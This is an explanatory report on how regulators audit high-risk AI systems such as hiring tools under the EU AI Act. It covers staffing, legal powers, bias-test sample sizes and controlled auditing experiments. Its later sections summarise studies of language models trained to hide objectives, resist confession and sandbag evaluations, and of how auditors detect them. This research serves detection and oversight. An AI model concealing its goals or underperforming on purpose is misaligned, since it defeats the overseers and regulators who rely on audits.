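# Regulatory Capacity for Auditing High-Risk AI Systems: Staffing, Training and Tiered Sanctions

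## What a regulator does when it audits a high-risk AI system

A regulatory audit of an AI system is an examination, by or for a public authority, to decide whether the system meets legal requirements. For example, an employer might buy a tool that ranks job applicants, use it on three hundred applications for a vacancy, and interview the top ten. European law calls the company that develops and sells the tool the provider, and the employer the deployer. A rejected applicant receives little more than a rejection letter, but an authority that audits the tool can examine the data the provider used to train it, test whether older applicants score lower than younger ones with the same record, and check whether the provider and the employer each met their legal obligations.

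The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, was the world's first comprehensive law on AI. It bans a few practices, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other AI with few obligations or none. A system is high-risk because of its use or the product it forms part of. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The Commission gave more detail in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft classifies tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, and it covers freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council revised the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*,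 which moved several deadlines and changed how authorities divide some of their work.

### Four activities called "audit"

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, which differ in who pays, who sees the result and who can insist on an answer.

Before the tool goes on sale, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and documentation. This is called conformity assessment. According to *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, most of the listed high-risk uses, including employment, go through "internal control", a procedure that involves no outside body. The provider of a hiring tool therefore carries out and pays for the assessment itself, and its own staff see the findings. Nobody outside the company can compel answers at this stage, but authorities can later request the technical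 file that holds the paperwork.

Some conformity assessments are carried out by a notified body, an outside organisation, private or public, that a national authority has approved for the task. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI, and continues to monitor that system afterwards. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need this assessment if the provider has not fully applied the relevant technical standards or if no such standards exist. AI components of certain products, such as medical devices, also need it where product law already requires an outside assessment. The provider applies to the body and pays it. Both see the findings, and the national authority that approved the body learns whether it issued or refused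 a certificate. The body cannot fine anyone, but it can refuse a certificate, and a provider that withholds documents should not expect to get one.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, points out that notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess. Those companies nonetheless pay them. The European Commission may one day extend this kind of assessment to hiring tools, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work. A shortage of qualified assessors would therefore count in law as a reason to let providers keep checking themselves.

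The employer might commission a private audit before it buys the tool, or the provider might commission one to reassure customers. Whoever commissions the audit pays for it, sets the questions and decides who reads the report, unless a law such as New York City's on hiring tools requires publication. The auditor can ask only for what the contract allows, and if the client refuses, can do little more than record the refusal or withdraw. Private auditors also have a role in public enforcement. The AI Office, the department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, may appoint independent auditors to help it. The EU also requires very large online platforms to undergo audits, and it uses those audits, together with the platforms' own risk assessments, as the starting point for assessing any AI built into a platform.

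An examination by a public authority is the only one of the four activities that carries a general power to compel a company to answer. Authorities can demand documents, data sets and, under tighter conditions, source code. The public normally pays, although the AI Office may recover its full costs from a company that has broken the rules. Authorities generally keep what they obtain confidential. Equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights can get the documentation they need through the authority, and the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the companies' names and any penalties. The term "regulatory audit" applies only to this activity, even though the official who opens the case will probably start with the file from the provider's own check.

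### What an authority needs

Regulatory capacity is the staff, skills, money, tools and legal powers that an authority can use to apply a law. *Article 70* of the EU AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, adequate infrastructure, and enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and the relevant law. Member states must review those needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate, but the Act gives no figure for what counts as adequate.

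Suppose an applicant complains to the national authority that the hiring tool ranks older people lower. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file such a complaint, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The case can then fail at several points.

If the authority has too few staff, it can't investigate the complaint promptly, and the employer fills the vacancy and many more in the meantime. If the staff lack the right skills, they can obtain the provider's training data and still be unable to tell whether the system discriminates by age. The data may contain no column for age, so an official has to realise that graduation year or length of career can stand in for it, and has to know how large a difference in scores chance alone would produce. The authority also needs money if it wants to hire an outside statistician for a month, or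 if the provider challenges the decision in court and it needs lawyers.

The authority also needs tools, which are easy to overlook. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, access to data may take place remotely through an application programming interface, which lets one computer program query another. The authority needs secure machines to hold the personal data of thousands of applicants, and software that can submit test applications in bulk and record the scores. Without these tools, its right of access yields little more than documents. Finally, the authority needs powers to act when the provider declines to cooperate, because otherwise it can only repeat its request.

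An authority may see source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An authority without staff who can run those tests would struggle to show that they were insufficient, so a lack of skills can keep it from using a legal power. It can pay for a statistician's time or borrow experts from another authority, but only the legislature can grant it a power it lacks.

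### Who supervises what in the EU

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. The names come from EU product law, where market surveillance means checking goods that are already on sale. A market surveillance authority does the same for AI systems. It takes complaints, investigates, orders corrections and imposes penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies and never examines AI systems itself.

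Governments have wide freedom in how they set this up. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland spread market surveillance across 15 existing bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025. As of 17 June 2026, by the same site's count, nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had done so in part, and six had named none.

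The AI Office, rather than any national authority, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since the 2026 amendments, it also solely supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions in the European Commission's *Article 75* include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, but not employment. The AI Office can therefore supervise one hiring tool while a national authority supervises another that looks identical to an applicant.

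| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool whose provider uses another company's general-purpose model, or none | National market surveillance authority |
| Hiring tool whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office for the provider; national authority for an unrelated employer |
| Hiring tool built into a very large online platform | AI Office for the provider; national authority for an unrelated employer |
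| Credit-scoring system that a bank uses for its lending | National financial supervisor, unless the state names another authority |
| High-risk systems for policing, border control or the courts | Data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same legal conditions |
| AI in a medical device | The authority that already supervises the device, unless the state names another |
| AI system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

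Because supervision is split, national authorities sometimes need the AI Office to act or to supply information. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office then has up to four months to state whether it will act. If a hiring tool is built on another company's model, the national authority may be unable to complete its investigation without information about that model. Once it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

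A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities, but takes no decisions about companies. The panel had recently held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described it in August 2026. It may be the quickest way for a small authority to get specialist skill, though member states may have to pay the experts' fees. The European AI Board, which has one representative per member state, also coordinates and gives guidance.

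### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the amending regulation moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, also has the Act taking full effect in 2028.

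The legislators took machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by the same date in August 2028.

Many hiring tools will stay outside the rules for a time even after December 2027. A system already on the market before that date falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This test applies to the type and model, so a provider that sold its first copy in October 2027 may still sell new copies of the unchanged tool in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The number of tools open to a full audit will therefore start low and grow as providers redesign their products. When software is updated often, an auditor may first have to decide whether its design has changed significantly.

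Other parts of the Act already apply. Eight bans, including one on emotion recognition in the workplace, took effect in February 2025. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing these bans, transparency rules such as the labelling of deepfakes, and the rules for general-purpose models. A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

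No authority has yet audited a hiring tool against the Act's high-risk requirements, so the evidence on whether authorities can do it well is indirect. Legal texts establish what an authority may do and the maximum penalties it may impose, but not how much enforcement will happen. Controlled tests, in which researchers give auditors a system with known faults, measure what a competent person can find with a given level of access. Budgets and headcounts show whether authorities have the staff to do the work. Surveys record what regulators believe they lack, though an agency hoping for more money has reason to report a shortage. Enforcement records from data protection and other fields document what authorities did with similar powers, but they omit breaches that nobody found. Theory can work out which schedule of penalties ought to deter a company that weighs costs against the chance of getting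 caught, but real companies may not behave that way. Field trials come closest to showing cause and effect, because researchers changed how inspections or audits worked for some firms and not for others. These trials took place in other regulated industries, and how far their results carry over to software is uncertain.

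## The steps of an audit and the expertise each step needs

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires an authority's staff to know several subjects in depth: how AI works, how computers store and process data, cybersecurity, data protection law, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. They must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. According to the European Commission's current text, the July 2026 amendments to Article 70 changed only a later paragraph, on the advice that authorities give to companies.

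Very few people know all of these subjects well. The article describes the staff as a group, so an authority can comply by having a statistician, a security engineer and several lawyers who each cover some of the subjects. How such a team divides the work on a case depends on the powers it can use at each step.

### The powers behind an audit

Most of the powers come from an older law, Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which Article 74 of the AI Act applies to AI systems as it does to other products. Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's law database, each member state must at least empower its authorities to demand documents, technical specifications and data, inspect without notice, enter business premises and open investigations on their own initiative. Authorities must also be able to obtain product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.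 A member state may let the authority use these powers directly or require it to apply to a court first, so officials may need a judge's approval to enter an office in some countries but not others.

For high-risk systems, Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, and access to source code as a last resort. The right to data sets applies only to providers, so an authority that wants the employer's records of how it used the rankings has to rely on the general power to demand documents and data. The European Commission's text marks no change to Article 74 in 2026 either.

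Lawyers already disagree about how far these powers reach. In the legal commentary *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out that authorities may inspect and take samples "remotely, as appropriate". They note that this seems to mean from a different country than the company's, but that nothing in the Act confirms it. The Act also doesn't explain when access to data sets is "relevant" and "necessary". A provider with good lawyers could contest each of these words before it hands anything over. The general regulation may also change, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists it among three laws that the Commission plans to review together as a "European product act".

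### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

The closest precedent for an audit of the hiring tool comes from the UK. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools searched databases for suitable candidates, some scored CVs and written applications, and others assessed people through games or interviews. The ICO left out generative AI and biometric methods such as emotion detection.

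The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes audits that covered the same ten areas at each company, including contracts, security, training data, bias and human review. The auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and examined design documents and system specifications. The published method does not mention the ICO running its own tests on the tools. The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. When the ICO (2024) announced the results, it also published questions for employers to ask before buying such a tool.

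The acceptance rate is weak evidence about enforcement, because the companies had agreed to the audits and made their improvements voluntarily. A provider facing an order to withdraw its product would have more reason to argue. The ICO followed up only where significant risks remained, and in those cases it confirmed that companies had worked towards the changes. The audit findings are more useful, because they show what competent staff can discover from documents and interviews alone.

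### An audit of the hiring tool, step by step

The table sets out the steps for the complaint about age, with the power that each step relies on and the skills it needs.

| Step | Legal power | Technical skill | Legal skill | Typical failure when a skill is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the law applies | Own-initiative investigation; request for the provider's own classification | Establish what the tool does and what changed between versions | Classification, start dates, division of work with the AI Office | Months go into a case that belongs to another authority |
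| Request documents | Demand for documents and specifications | Notice what a technical file leaves out | Frame a request that is relevant and necessary | A thick file arrives and nobody sees that test results are missing |
| Check the data | Full access to the provider's data sets | Data analysis, including stand-ins for age | Data protection law | Staff take the absence of an age column as proof that age plays no part |
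| Test performance and group differences | Samples under a cover identity; reverse engineering | Experimental design and statistics | Discrimination law and its exceptions | Staff mistake chance for discrimination, or the reverse |
| Examine human oversight and logs | Demand for the employer's records | Log analysis | Separate duties of provider and employer | Staff accept that "a human decides" without checking |
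| Interview staff | Inspection of premises; demand for information | Follow-up questions to engineers | Interview procedure and accurate records | Answers stay general, or the authority can't use them later |
| Write findings | Decision that states its exact grounds | Analysis that others can repeat | Reasoning, confidentiality, the right to be heard | A court annuls a finding that was correct |
| Order corrections | Orders to correct, restrict or withdraw | Judge whether a fix works, then retest | Proportionality and deadlines | The provider removes one stand-in for age and leaves another |

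**Whether the law applies.** The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but a provider can argue that its tool falls outside the category. Zenner (2024) notes in *The AI Act*, a list of the tasks that the Act gives to member states, that authorities can then request the provider's documentation and assessment. An official has to compare that assessment with what the software does, since a company may sell a tool as an "assistant" when in practice it decides who gets an interview. For a tool already on sale before December 2027, the case may also depend on whether a later update was a significant change. A provider might describe an update as maintenance when it has retrained the whole ranking model. An engineer can establish that the model was retrained, and a lawyer then has to argue that the change was significant.

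**Documents.** Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published 16 guides and 13 checklists that indicate what a regulator expects to find. They came from a pilot in which the authorities and developers applied the Act to real systems. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, the guide on technical documentation calls for a description of the development process, the training, validation and test data, risk management, performance measures and human oversight. Separate guides cover topics including data governance, accuracy, robustness, logs and incidents. One guide uses decision trees to help companies determine whether a system, such as a staff selection tool, is high-risk.

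The guides aren't binding, and they came out before the July 2026 amendments. Those amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, let small and mid-sized companies simplify their technical documentation, so the file on a start-up's hiring tool may be thin and still lawful. Companies can also use the guides' checklists to show that they took care. A file built around the regulator's own checklist will tend to look complete, so an auditor has to compare it with the system.

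If the provider bought a model or other components from a supplier, the authority should also ask for the written agreement between them, which must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Comparing both sides' documents can expose gaps that neither set shows alone. The ICO found a provider whose privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the provider's.

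**Data.** The auditor next checks where the data came from, whom it represents and whether the provider kept training and test data apart. If the same applicants appear in both sets, the tool will score better in tests than in real use. One company in the ICO's audits had tried to split its database at random into training, testing and validation sets, but the auditors couldn't tell how it kept them separate in practice, and the split did nothing to make the sets representative. An analyst with access to the data could look for duplicate applicants with a short query, but an authority without an analyst has to rely on the provider's assurance.

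Measuring bias requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Several providers guessed gender and ethnicity, often from people's names, and the ICO concluded that such guesses were too unreliable for measuring bias. Suppose a tool selects 10% of one group and 6% of another group of equal size. The impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.60. If the provider assigns three in ten people in each group to the wrong group, the measured rates become 8.8% and 7.2%, and the ratio rises to 0.82. Many of the providers used the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio of at least 0.80 is acceptable, so this tool would pass, and an auditor who read only the bias report would miss the real disparity.

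EU law's new Article 4a, which replaces a similar provision, lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and they meet strict conditions. (Age isn't in this category, so the complaint about the hiring tool doesn't depend on the article.) The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An authority that audits the system a year later may therefore find that the data has been lawfully deleted, and will have to work from the test results and the provider's records of why it needed the data. The article also bars access by "other parties" and doesn't explain how this fits with an authority's right to full access.

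**Tests.** The auditor should first ask whether the ranking predicts anything useful. One provider that the ICO audited had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random". The ICO took into account that the tool gave only indicative grades, in very limited areas, to trained managers who could change them. It added that this standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions without human intervention. The auditors therefore had to know how much weight employers gave to the grades as well as how accurate the grades were.

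The auditor next checks for differences between groups. Suppose 120 of the 300 applicants for the vacancy are over 50, and two of them reach the top ten. The selection rates are 1.7% for older applicants and 4.4% for younger ones, an impact ratio of about 0.38. That ratio is low, but one vacancy is too small a sample to show that the tool disadvantages older applicants. If it had picked ten names at random, two or fewer older applicants would have been chosen about one time in six. The auditor could pool many vacancies, or submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the dates, so that any difference in score comes from age.

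The power to take samples under a cover identity appears to let an official open an employer account and submit such pairs without the provider's knowledge. Unlike access to source code, reverse engineering doesn't require that other methods have failed first, but it must be proportionate. If the tests show a gap, legal analysis must follow, because EU law permits some differences in treatment by age where an employer can justify them.

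**Oversight and logs.** AESIA's guide on human oversight includes the principles that people should understand the system's limits, interpret its results and have the authority to override it. A team with an analyst can check the override against the employer's records by counting how often recruiters interviewed someone from outside the top ten. If nobody did so in 200 vacancies, recruiters may have no real power to override the ranking, though they may also have agreed with it each time. If the logs record scores without the version of the model that produced them, the authority can't tell which version scored the complainant.

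The ICO found that where human review had no formal procedure, the reviewers typically had no training and worked inconsistently. An authority should be careful about treating a similar finding as a breach, because the amended Article 4 requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee a specific level in any individual.

**Interviews.** Engineers often know things that the documents leave out. Officials learn more from specific questions than from asking whether the company tests for bias. For example, asking where the group labels came from may reveal that the company guessed them from names. The AI Office has an express power to question staff during an inspection and record their answers. Regulation 2019/1020 does not expressly give national authorities this power, but its list of powers is a minimum, so member states may add it. The companies consented to the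 ICO's interviews, so those interviews are poor evidence of what happens when an engineer does not want to answer.

### Findings that survive an appeal

Under Regulation 2019/1020, an authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond before making a decision, and the decision must state its exact grounds. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The AI Office follows a more elaborate procedure in its cases, sending the company preliminary findings and giving it access to the file.

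These rules are the main reason legal and technical staff should work on the same file from the first day. The provider's engineers will use the response period to try to repeat the authority's tests. If the authority didn't save the test applications, the settings, the date and the version of the tool, and the provider has since updated the software, nobody can repeat the tests, and the provider can argue that the result was an accident. Before the first test, the lawyer, who knows that the decision will need this evidence, has to agree with the engineer, who knows which details to save, on what to record. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but Regulation 2019/1020 doesn't list that power for national authorities, so their own records are more important.

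Auditors can find some faults only by reading the legal and technical material together. One company in the ICO's audits stated publicly that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but its database restarted the one-year period whenever a profile changed, so the company kept most profiles indefinitely. A lawyer who read only the policy would have missed this, as would an engineer who examined only the database.

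The authority has to state its exact grounds while protecting the provider's trade secrets. To prove that the tool penalises long careers, a statistician may want to show how much weight the model gives each item on a CV, which the provider will call confidential. In AI Office cases, the amended Act provides for negotiated disclosure of the file, excluding confidential information and internal documents, but lets the Office use whatever it needs to prove a breach. National authorities will have to balance the two under their own procedural law. The lawyer and the statistician would probably write two versions of the findings, both of which have to support the same conclusion.

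The authority can require the provider to bring the tool into compliance within a set period, to warn users or to stop selling it. If the provider does nothing, the authority must ensure that the tool is restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and must inform the public. An order that names a test, a threshold and a date is much easier to check than an order to "remove age bias", which would be hard to enforce because the two sides could disagree for months about whether the provider had complied. Only someone who understands the tool can write such a specific order. Retesting the tool also takes staff time, but member states may let authorities recover the full costs of a case from a company that broke the rules.

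### In-house specialists or outside experts

An authority can employ its own specialists for this work, or rely on general inspectors and lawyers who call in experts when a case needs them. The choice depends partly on whether a new agency or an existing one supervises AI. Spain created an agency solely for AI in 2023. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou recount that the Netherlands began that same year to build AI supervision inside its existing digital infrastructure authority, with funding from the Commission and technical support from UNESCO.

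Article 70(3) of the Act requires expertise that is "permanently available", which favours in-house specialists. The conditions in the source-code rule are also harder to meet if the authority must sign a contract before each test. Even when the authority hires an outside expert, it needs staff who can write the expert's instructions and judge the report. An official who doesn't understand the report can't defend it when the provider's engineers challenge it at the hearing. Outside experts also create risks to confidentiality and independence, because many people who understand hiring tools work, or hope to work, for companies that sell them.

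Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite the law professor Lilian Edwards, who warned that authorities with a background in product safety might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. Data protection authorities have more experience with fundamental rights, but the commentary describes them as already struggling to keep up with their work.

The argument for generalists is that the work varies. Zenner counted 88 national responsibilities under the Act, 55 of them categories of enforcement activity, and many consist of receiving notifications, registering them and checking paperwork. Hiring machine-learning engineers to do this would be expensive. The technical cases also differ greatly. The amended Act's codes for approving notified bodies distinguish between systems that process text, images, audio and structured data, generative AI, and older rule-based methods. A specialist in ranking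 text may be of little help with face recognition, and a small country might see one face recognition case in two years.

The law also provides ways for authorities to get help. The AI Office may appoint outside auditors and may borrow investigators from a national authority with its agreement. National authorities can ask the scientific panel for help. Regulation 2019/1020 lets the Commission designate public laboratories to test products for authorities that lack the capacity. It also lets one country's authority ask another's for information it can't obtain itself, which matters when the provider of the hiring tool has its offices abroad. The other authority must normally reply within 30 days, but it may refuse if the request would substantially impair its own work, so this help is least certain when every authority is short of staff.

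None of this evidence compares the results of the two models, so any preference between them is tentative. The Act does seem to rule out complete reliance on outsiders, but it doesn't require every authority to employ a specialist in every technology. The steps of the audit suggest which skills an authority should have on its staff. Almost every case needs someone who can read a technical file, analyse data, design a fair test and explain the result to a lawyer, so an authority has good reason to employ people with those skills. Far fewer cases need a review of source code or a knowledge of psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and personality. An auditor would need psychometrics for a tool that assesses applicants through games, but few authorities could keep a full-time specialist in it busy.

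## Controlled tests of what auditors can find

An authority with the right staff can still miss a fault if it has too little data, access or time. Researchers have tested how much of each an audit needs, mostly by planting faults for auditors to find. For bias tests, part of the answer can be calculated without an experiment.

### How many applicants a bias test needs

Suppose the hiring tool selects 20% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.80. The auditor sees only a sample of decisions, and the rates in any sample vary by chance. By convention, auditors accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist (the power of the test). Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people needed.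 With two groups of equal size, it becomes:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.04² = 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,443 applicants in each group

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance, respectively. The second bracket measures how much the two selection rates vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the gap between the rates, so a gap half as large needs roughly four times as many applicants.

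A sample of this size can show that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds a particular limit. If the law allowed a gap of two percentage points and the true gap was four, the auditor would have to divide by 0.02² and would need about 5,771 applicants in each group.

The table applies the same formula to tools that select fewer people and to groups that make up a small share of applicants. In every row, the impact ratio is 0.80 and the smaller group has the lower rate.

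| Selection rates | Smaller group's share of applicants | Applicants needed in total | Of whom in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | Half | 770 | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | Half | 2,886 | 1,443 |
| 10% and 8% | Half | 6,414 | 3,207 |
| 5% and 4% | Half | 13,470 | 6,735 |
| 20% and 16% | 10% | 7,457 | 746 |
| 20% and 16% | 5% | 13,997 | 700 |
| 5% and 4% | 10% | 34,244 | 3,425 |

Extra applicants from the larger group can't make up for too few from the smaller one. At rates of 20% and 16%, the auditor needs at least 659 people from the smaller group, even with a million from the larger one.

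An audit of one small employer can expose gross discrimination, but it can't rule out moderate discrimination. With the same mix of ages and the same ten interviews per 300 applications as in the earlier vacancy, an auditor needs about 19,200 applications, or 64 such vacancies, to detect a true impact ratio of 0.80. An employer filling two such posts a year would need 32 years to produce them. If the true rates were the 1.7% and 4.4% seen in that vacancy, four vacancies would be enough. With 300 applicants in two equal groups and true rates of 20% and 16%, the auditor has only about a 15% chance of detecting the gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the rates are equal.

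The four-fifths rule doesn't solve this problem. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes it as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, but *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that it is not an appropriate test statistic and that significance tests are more consistent. The arithmetic supports this criticism when samples are small. If a tool selects 20% of both groups in the long run and each group has 150 applicants, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will still fall below 0.80 in about a third of samples.

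Experiments with real audit data produced similar results. *Access Denied* (2025) repeated audits on smaller and smaller samples and found that the results became unreliable below about 1,000 records. When the sample was cut by 70%, only 68% of the estimates stayed within the original margin of error. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), which examined a different measure of bias, found that statistical power stayed low even with 2,000 records if the groups or outcomes were unbalanced.

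Poor data on group membership increases the number of applicants an audit needs. In the earlier example of a provider that guessed applicants' groups, its mistakes shrank the measured gap from four percentage points to 1.6, which raises the number needed in each group from about 718 to about 4,505. The number also depends on the choice of measure. An auditor who wants to know whether the tool rejects well-qualified older people more often than well-qualified younger ones needs somebody to establish who was well qualified. In Singh and colleagues' example using income data, a comparison of this kind needed about 1.6 times as many people as a comparison of selection rates.

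The auditor can get more data by pooling decisions from every employer that uses the tool, which is a reason to audit the provider. But the auditor still has to compare applicants within each vacancy. If older people apply more often for jobs with hundreds of applicants, their pooled selection rate will be lower even if the tool treats everyone alike.

An authority needs far fewer cases if it uses pairs of test applications that differ only in their dates, because differences between applicants drop out. If the older version does worse in 5% of pairs and better in 1%, again a gap of four points, the standard formula for paired yes-or-no results gives about 292 pairs. Smaller effects require more pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each characteristic, and the smallest effects it detected were around two percentage points. An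 authority can write as many pairs as it likes, so the method works even for a tool with one small customer. However, it only measures how the tool reacts to dates, and the CVs of real older applicants differ in other ways too.

Results close to a threshold may also change when a test is repeated. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. In one comparison, six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the threshold changed, while none of the other 43 did. An authority that expects an appeal should therefore report the margin of error with the verdict, and be cautious about fining a company when that margin includes the threshold.

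### What more access adds

An authority may want a company's source code, its training data or only the ability to query the system. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which auditors had different levels of access. The researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, and gave four teams up to three days to find it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth team had only black-box access, meaning it could send inputs and see outputs, and it failed. Because only one team had this limited access, we can't tell whether it failed because of the access or because of the team. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment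 auditing agents*, which gave AI agents the same task in July 2025, suggests that the data was important. It found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings were key to finding the objective.

A larger test gave weaker evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many varied test inputs. Tools for reading the model's internals helped with the easier models but lowered success by three to four percentage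 points on those with the strongest training against confession.

The two results are compatible, because *AuditBench* didn't test access to training data. Together they suggest that an authority would gain more from training data and unlimited queries than from access to the model's internals. The *AuditBench* agent also used its tools poorly. It never used one of them in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and it followed false leads from some tools. Human inspectors may behave differently, but buying a tool doesn't guarantee that an authority will use it well.

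Determined concealment makes the task much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test led by the UK AI Security Institute in which a team of three or four people classified one of five models correctly after 160 person-hours, and two of five after 80 more hours and wider access. A firm could also show the auditor a different system from the one its customers use, which makes the power to take samples under a cover identity more important.

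### From the laboratory to hiring and credit

The success rates in these language-model tests are a poor guide to audits of hiring or credit systems. The auditors had to search an enormous range of possible behaviours for something that the model would not reveal. An official investigating a complaint of age discrimination has an easier job in two respects, because the official starts with a specific question and a ranking tool doesn't usually obstruct measurement.

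Real audits are harder in other respects. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. The laboratory auditors also received a working model and, in some cases, orderly data. Even skilled auditors can't recover scores that were never logged, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes companies with incomplete documentation and inadequate logs, whose developers often regard record-keeping as optional.

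A closer match comes from medicine, where Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used data on 19,435 stroke patients to build models that predict death or dependency from 25 facts about each patient. Credit-scoring models have much the same form. Liu and Yang made 24 flawed copies, each of which either underestimated the risk for a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or contained a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. They mixed these with eight clean models and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit each one three times through queries alone.

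The AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical run took 16 minutes. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Access to the weights hardly helped. For the two models on which Liu and Yang tested this, the auditor's description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers that used simulated patients, also found that AI auditors did as well without the weights.

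This is the best available evidence that an authority could audit a credit model without its source code, which it may demand only as a last resort. But the test was made easier for the auditor, because the instructions named the three kinds of problem and the flaws were large. The subgroup errors could cut a 20% chance of selection to about 8%. A tool that just meets the four-fifths rule cuts it to 16%, a shift only about a quarter as large on the scale that the models use. The experiment doesn't show that the auditor would have found a disparity that small.

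These results apply less directly to hiring tools. The clinical models took 25 defined inputs, so the auditor could change one and hold the rest constant. A CV is free text, and a tool may respond to a phrase, a gap between jobs or the name of a school. The auditor can still run paired tests, but has to guess first which features to vary. The auditor would also need to be able to submit many test applications. In each clinical audit, the auditor could send the model any number of made-up patients, but a hiring tool's provider might limit test applications or charge for them.

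### Whether AI tools can replace scarce experts

Anthropic said in 2025 that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful tests was close to impossible, and gave this as one reason for building automated auditors. On the task from March 2025, its agent succeeded 13% of the time on its own and 42% when the researchers combined findings from many runs. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the large number of transcripts it produced.

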